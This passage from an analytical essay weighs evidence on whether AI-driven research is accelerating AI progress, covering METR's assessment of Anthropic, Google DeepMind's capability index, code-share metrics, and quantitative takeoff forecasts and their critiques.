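The redacted evidence is not necessarily decisive. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that METR staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

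### A steady pace at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

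A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He said this in an interview published on November 29, which The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The two statements can both be true. Suppose research is getting harder, so that without AI progress would have slowed to two-thirds of its earlier pace. If AI makes the research 1.5 times as fast, the index keeps rising at the old rate. AI is then a major factor in every gain, even though progress has not accelerated. For the same reason, comparing progress with its historical pace can underestimate AI's contribution at Anthropic too.

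Kavukcuoglu may also have been talking about more recent work, or speaking loosely. An interview is weaker evidence than a tracked index, but the index is Google DeepMind's own and may not be comparable with Anthropic's. The companies themselves could also differ. If Anthropic delegates more of its research to AI, or has moved more chips to experiments, its progress could accelerate first. We can't yet tell how much of the difference comes from the companies and how much from the indexes, so it would be useful for an outside team to measure both companies with the same method.

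### Why a share of code is not a speed-up

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest internal figure to understand, but one of the least informative. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merges. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day, and AI starts adding 400 lines of tests a day. AI now writes 80 percent of the code, but research speeds up only if the tests are useful.

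Even when all the code is needed, Amdahl's law limits the gain. If coding takes a quarter of a project's time and AI does 80 percent of it instantly, the project goes only 1.25 times as fast. Once AI writes nearly all the code, the share it writes can't rise much further, although AI may keep getting more useful.

Measuring the amount of code has similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's eightfold increase in code per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

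The share of research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision is a better measure of automation than the share of code it writes, because it also covers deciding how to carry out the work. Anthropic's figure for this share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

The 26 percent figure still doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If that 26 percent once took 26 percent of researchers' time and now takes none, research goes about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if AI also does useful work that nobody would have had time for, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking the results. The next 26 percent may also be harder to hand over, since a company will normally start with the tasks AI does best. For an explosion, it matters whether the remaining 74 percent keeps shrinking and whether it includes decisions on which everything else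 depends.

### From clear tasks to open-ended work

Most of the evidence from inside Anthropic concerns tasks with a clear goal and an answer that someone can grade. In one recurring test, each new model tries to make a training program run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But Anthropic's real training code has presumably been optimised for years, so Mythos Preview can't make it 52 times faster. In the test, the model also doesn't have to decide what to improve or how to measure it.

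AI is likely to improve fastest on tasks that can be scored automatically, because developers can train models on them directly. Benchmarks mostly consist of such tasks, so a benchmark index could rise twice as fast as before while models' ability to choose a good research direction improves at the old rate. The index could also understate progress if staff find uses for a new model that no benchmark covers.

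Experiments can avoid some of these difficulties. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

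Participants were randomly assigned a model, so the result is unlikely to reflect better participants choosing the better model, and it doesn't depend on how productive anyone felt. But the study was a pilot with a single, clearly specified task. It compared two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. It also counted only active human time, not time spent waiting for programs to finish. Research as a whole could speed up by much less than 1.8-fold at a company where experiments have to wait for chips.

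### Which figures would reveal a bottleneck?

An overall speed-up can't show which input limits research, because progress depends on all the inputs at once. To identify the limiting input, companies would have to record what happens at each step of the research.

| Constraint | What a company could record | Sign that the constraint binds |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Human and AI research effort behind each doubling of efficiency, with experimental compute held steady | Doubling total effort brings less than one doubling of efficiency |
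| Experimental compute | How long good experiments wait for chips, and how teams do when they randomly receive more | Extra chips speed up research much more than extra AI researchers do |
| Data | Compute and expert time spent on training data for each equal gain | This cost grows faster than AI's capacity to do the work |
| Tasks that need people | Staff hours per project, divided by type of task | Hours pile up in a few tasks and new models don't reduce them |
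| Coordination | How many agents' results duplicate earlier ones or fail when someone repeats them | Larger teams produce more of these and hardly any more progress |
| Training time | Tested improvements waiting for the next training run | The backlog grows although runs take as long as before |
| Safety reviews | Days that finished models wait for approval | Waiting takes up a growing share of each round |

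Some of these figures are easy to misread on their own. AI researchers can fill any number of chips with poor experiments, so busy chips don't prove that compute is the bottleneck. Long hours on a task don't prove that people are the bottleneck, because those hours may be easy to replace. Randomized comparisons, such as the one for experimental compute, are more reliable than totals.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The compute data could largely settle the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli if it separates research from training and goes back to before October 2025. However, midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits compute between capabilities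 and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

The three measures would help much less with diminishing returns, data or training time. Those figures are also the ones competitors would most like to see, so companies have reason to keep them private. A regulator could examine them without publishing them, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full findings. Even if the company withheld the details but said publicly which constraint it expects to limit progress first, outsiders would have a prediction to check later.

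## How do forecasters who use quantitative models reply?

Several forecasters moved their dates earlier within weeks of METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. They used models, which are sets of equations that represent each constraint as a number. Their main reply to people who prefer to examine constraints one by one is that a list doesn't show how much each constraint slows progress, or what several do together. They also argue that people who avoid numbers still rely on guesses, but hide them.

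### Why put a number on a constraint?

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model was an early attempt to combine the constraints. It simulated spending on compute, hardware research, software research and partial automation together, so a shortage in one place could slow everything else. Later modelers borrowed a lot from it.

Davidson's model also turned out to have weaknesses, which others could find because he had published his numbers. AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, argues in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that some of his key parameters were far off, and that correcting them moves the model's median date for AI that transforms the economy from about 2040 to about 2030.

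Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had a similar experience with a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI. Sanders's median estimate was that running such an AI would take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more compute than running GPT-4. Kokotajlo thought this was much too high, and the two had a productive argument about it. If Sanders had written only that transformative AI would be too expensive to run, they might never have discovered that they disagreed by a factor of a billion.

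### titotal's objection

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model behind AI 2027's dates. The model estimated when AI would be able to do any coding task that a leading company's best engineer can do. One version extended METR's trend in time horizons. (An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, where length means how long people take.)

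titotal pointed out that many curves fit the past data and lead to very different dates. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In each row the time horizon first doubles after four months, and the other columns show how many months it takes to grow further.

| Each later doubling takes | 3 doublings | 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | Infinite time horizon |
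|---|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the one before | 12 | 40 | 80 | Never |
| 10% less time | 10.8 | 26 | 35 | 40 |
| 15% less time | 10.3 | 21 | 26 | 27 |

After three doublings the curves are less than two months apart, a gap that is hard to detect in noisy data, but later they differ enormously. If each doubling is 15 percent shorter than the one before, it also hardly matters how capable an AI has to be to replace programmers, because making the requirement a thousand times as demanding adds only about four months.

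The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique, but defended giving a lot of weight to the possibility that each doubling takes less time than the last. It argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doublings would never reach. It also argues that someone who can manage a 100-year project needs few new skills to manage a 500-year one. These are decent reasons to expect the curve to bend eventually, but they don't establish when it will bend, which the forecast date depends on.

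In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Eli Lifland, who did much of the modelling, calls the shape of this curve one of the method's two biggest limitations. He based it largely on his own sense of how much harder longer tasks are. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that disagreement about the shape can produce "vastly different predictions". They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue.

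titotal's broader objection was that a weakly grounded curve lends a guess false authority. Physicists want a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a record of matching data before anyone makes decisions based on it, and titotal thought this one had neither. titotal declined to offer a rival model, expecting that precise yearly forecasts would "only cement overconfidence", and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

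The AI Futures Project replied that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. Ignoring AI because it is too speculative amounts to assuming that it won't change the legal profession soon. Planning for extreme uncertainty doesn't avoid the problem, because someone who is very uncertain could think transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years, or that it has a substantial chance of arriving in the next five, and the best career choice would differ between the two.

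### What the corrections showed

The AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. One bug that titotal found had made the median date nine months too early. After the group addressed all the problems the two critics raised and a few smaller ones it found itself, the median in the time-horizon version moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

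Both sides can cite this episode. Critics could find the errors because the model was public, and they could not have checked an intuition in the same way. But a shift of more than two years also shows how unreliable the original date was. The group says it never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and compares the scenario to a military wargame, which can be useful preparation even if its details are wrong.

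Some readers took the numbers more seriously than the forecasters did. Lifland says that many people focused on 2027 exactly, and that journalists attributed his forecast to Kokotajlo even though the label beside the graph had Lifland's name on it. He also says the group used the timelines and takeoff models mostly to explain its reasoning, not to derive the story, and that changing the story's dates would have taken too much work. But the compute forecasts went almost directly into the scenario.

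One defender of the scenario went further, arguing that people who forecast something so complicated rely mainly on a mental picture, which takes in far more than a formal model can, and use the model to check that the picture isn't crazy. This is probably how people make such forecasts, and it answers the complaint that the curve can't support the whole scenario. But it also means that titotal is partly right, because a model that its makers adjust to fit their judgement isn't independent evidence for that judgement.

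For example, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Much of the change came from new data, but he had also lowered the time horizon such an AI would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That may have been sensible, but anyone who saw only the new date could have assumed it was based entirely on data.

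### A bottleneck as a falling elasticity

A quantitative model can include bottlenecks. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, a loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, and a bottleneck is a fall in one of them. If AI researchers run short of experimental compute, for example, the link from AI capability to better algorithms weakens, and the whole loop weakens in proportion. A shortage of human labour or of compute for running AI researchers weakens the same link, while a shortage of training data or training compute limits AI capability directly.

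This approach has an advantage over the production functions used earlier. Nobody knows the right equation for combining people, AI and compute, but a company could measure today's elasticity without that equation. However, the company couldn't tell from that measurement how quickly the elasticity will fall.

To test whether progress can currently sustain its own acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

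return to research × rise in research effort per unit of capability × rise in capability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research corresponds to *r*, and one unit of capability is one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows where each number comes from.

| Factor | Value | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Efficiency triples each year, and so, by assumption, does research effort |
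| Rise in capability from better algorithms | 6.5 | The slope of index scores against the logarithm of training compute, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more compute |
| Rise in research effort per index point | About 9% | Anthropic engineers' own estimate that AI made them four times as productive |

With the first two values, the remaining factor must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each index point must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. At 15 percent per point, that nearly doubles research effort, which is roughly what the next doubling of efficiency requires.

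The 9 percent comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 didn't clearly show any productivity gain from AI, so the calculation assumes no gain at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level. If productivity quadrupled over the next 16 points, it rose about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. The figure also covers only people's work, and research needs compute too, so total research effort probably rose less.

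The conclusion that the loop is still too weak is therefore reasonable, but it is sensitive to the inputs. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's newer estimate suggests, the threshold falls to about 7 percent and the 9 percent estimate exceeds it. If it improves only 1.5-fold, as Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests for small models, the threshold rises to about 42 percent. The calculation also leaves out growth in the compute that runs AI researchers. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Including this growth would raise the estimated growth in research effort, which would lower the estimated return to research and raise the threshold.

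The productivity figure is just as uncertain. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. That is only about 2 to 4 percent for each of the same 16 points, which makes the loop roughly 3.5 to 7 times too weak. Ramez Naam's estimate of five to ten times overlaps with this range.

Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and an average since early 2025 would hide a recent increase. By October 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about twelve times. If their models gained fewer than about seven points while the reported speed-up rose from four to twelve, the gain in that period exceeded 15 percent per point. If labour makes up only half of research effort, that threshold falls to about 3.5 points.

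### A forecast with compute held fixed

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, forecasts what would happen after AI had fully automated AI research. It defines a year's worth of progress as the improvement that software and compute together produced in a recent year.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
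|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

This forecast includes several constraints. It assumes that the stock of compute never grows and that duplicated work reduces the benefit of running more AI researchers at once. *r* starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and falls to 0 as software approaches its limits. Those limits are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. The simulation draws these numbers at random many times and counts the results.

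Davidson and Houlden leave other constraints out of their model. They assume that nobody pauses the research for safety or legal reasons, and they don't model data separately. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

The forecast depends heavily on how much faster research becomes at the moment of full automation. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast, and that software progress then speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with every doubling in that range equally likely. Software supplied about half of recent progress, so making three years' worth of total progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and making ten years' worth requires it to improve twenty times as fast. If the pace stayed constant after the initial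 jump, the chance of exceeding sixfold would be about 60 percent, and the chance of exceeding twentyfold would be about 17 percent.

These figures nearly match the published ones. Feedback makes some simulated explosions faster and others slower, but the headline probabilities seem to depend more on the assumed jump than on feedback. The range for the jump comes from small surveys of researchers, rough calculations and deliberate caution.

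Whether progress keeps accelerating after the jump depends on how the equation combines labour and experimental compute. The model sets ρ = 0, so a given percentage increase in labour always has the same percentage effect, however much labour there already is. In earlier work, Davidson's best guess for ρ was between −0.2 and 0. The table shows how *r* changes from the model's median case for other values of ρ in that range, assuming that labour has grown 900-fold and that labour and compute matter equally today.

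| ρ | Effect of 1% more labour on research effort | *r* after automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 1.2 |
| −0.05 | 0.42% | 1.0 |
| −0.1 | 0.34% | 0.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.20% | 0.5 |

So a value of ρ that Davidson considers quite plausible turns the median case from acceleration into slowdown. The forecast partly accounts for this, since its range for *r* includes all four results. Research could also still be very fast for a while. Even with ρ = −0.2, a 900-fold increase in labour initially makes progress about ten times faster, without any deduction for duplicated work.

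### Lifland's view of takeoff

In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of two years for takeoff, the period between automated coding and superintelligence, and about a 20 percent chance that it takes ten years or more. His median is longer than the roughly one year in the AI 2027 scenario. The interview came out in August 2026, but he seems to have recorded it before the April forecast update.

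The newer model behind this view separates coding from research judgement. Lifland expects a shortage of experiments to limit the value of coding fairly soon. As he recalls, even unlimited coding labour in the model makes software research only about 15 times as fast. Better judgement acts like extra compute, so a fast explosion in the model comes mostly from judgement.

Acceleration again depends on the product of two effects, that of software efficiency on AI's judgement and that of accumulated research on software efficiency. Suppose a tenfold gain in software efficiency makes AI's judgement three times as good, and the next tenfold gain requires 2.5 times as much accumulated research. Judgement then improves faster than research gets harder, so progress accelerates. If judgement only doubled, progress would slow down.

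Lifland's team estimates the first link from surveys about how much better a company's best researchers are than its typical ones, and from how quickly AI has moved through the human range in other fields. It estimates the second from the history of AI since about 2012. Lifland says almost nobody outside the companies had studied the first link, although the speed of takeoff depends on it. TasteVal has since begun to measure it, but only on small problems that someone else has chosen.

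The newer model also corrects a mistake in the original timelines model, which left out diminishing returns. In the original, AI that doubled the speed of research also doubled the pace of software progress from then on. The same mistake could easily occur in a verbal argument, but it is easier to find in an equation.

### What METR's finding changed

The newer model did badly on the severe test that METR's finding provided. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's estimates that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November.

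They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new observation. In these, the median date for an AI better than the best human researchers is February 2027. The median is later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters now all expect this milestone in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028.

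Discarding failed simulations is a standard way to learn from data, but it is risky if the model failed because of something its equations leave out. The remaining simulations come from the most extreme 4 percent, and most of them are probably that extreme because they have very strong feedback. If much of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra research compute, as Tadepalli argues, the method wrongly attributes that acceleration to strong feedback and projects the feedback into the future. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusions.

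Cotra made a simpler extrapolation. If AI already lets Anthropic's researchers work about ten times faster, they produce better AI sooner, and that AI speeds them up further. In her extrapolation, superintelligence follows within a year if this acceleration compounds. She calls the extrapolation naive and considers the tenfold figure very uncertain. The figure rests on a METR assessment whose most informative evidence Anthropic redacted.

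One measured speed-up shows that AI helps a lot now, but not that the next improvement will help as much. In Cotra's formula, going from a tenfold to a twentyfold speed-up of labour makes software research only 41 percent faster if experimental compute stays fixed, and part of that gain is offset as new ideas become harder to find. Compounding could still happen, but only if AI's usefulness to researchers grows very quickly.

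Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gets further by asking what the finding shows about each link in the loop:

| Link | How Davidson changed his view | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI provides more research labour | Much stronger than he thought | What drove the gain, such as faster coding or better research skills |
| More labour provides more total research effort | Slightly stronger | Whether compute caps progress at several times today's pace |
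| More research effort produces better AI | A bit stronger | How much of the acceleration came from non-AI causes |

The finding counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. It doesn't test the more moderate view that the speed-up is capped at, say, sixfold, because a twofold speed-up is well below that cap. Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but is "far from inevitable", and he is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project. He combines the two methods by using the structure of a model to decide which constraint each piece of evidence bears on, rather than relying on one number for all of them.

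*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), however, finds that forecasts overstate how well AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the AI 2027 scenario implies task lengths more than 100 times longer than those the companies measured. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's trend are 33 to 41 times too long. Much of the gap probably arises because benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work. A constant gap would delay the forecast dates without changing the growth rate, but Naam finds that the gap is widening.

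The same forecasters can get opposite impressions from different measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and later raised this to about 75 percent. In November, with Halstead and others, they judged AI's contribution to research speed to be five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be correct, but a forecaster who tracked only one measure would have been much more confident than the evidence allowed.

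### Which claims need a number?

Some objections to these forecasts are sound even without numbers. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied the automation of AI research. The AI Futures model treats the step from automating AI research to outperforming experts in every field as one more milestone, but sceptics expect that step to require data that AI companies don't have. METR's finding isn't evidence for either view. This objection concerns which evidence is relevant, so a more precise model wouldn't answer it.

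However, Tadepalli would need to estimate how long collecting the data takes to get from this objection to a date. A two-month delay would hardly change the forecast, while a five-year delay would rule out superintelligence in 2027. Similarly, the claim that compute will become a bottleneck is compatible with nearly every forecast here. An intelligence explosion can't happen through software alone if compute caps research at twice its present pace, but an enormous one could happen before research reaches a cap of a thousand times that pace.

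The modellers are right that a sceptic has to say how tight a constraint is before using it to rule out rapid progress. But they haven't shown that their own numbers are good enough to support a forecast of rapid progress. Small changes to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, the time-horizon curve or ρ reverse some of their conclusions, and nobody has measured these well. The models are currently more useful for identifying which measurements matter than for predicting dates.

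The gain in research productivity per index point is probably the best example, because the two sides should expect different results. The gain should fall with each new model if bottlenecks are tightening, but stay above the threshold if improvements are compounding. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to measure it by randomly assigning researchers more or less capable models.

METR ran a small version of this experiment in its pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and people with the newer model worked about 1.8 times as fast. That speedup would exceed the 15 percent threshold only if the models were less than about four index points apart and the gain on one coding task carried over to all of AI research.
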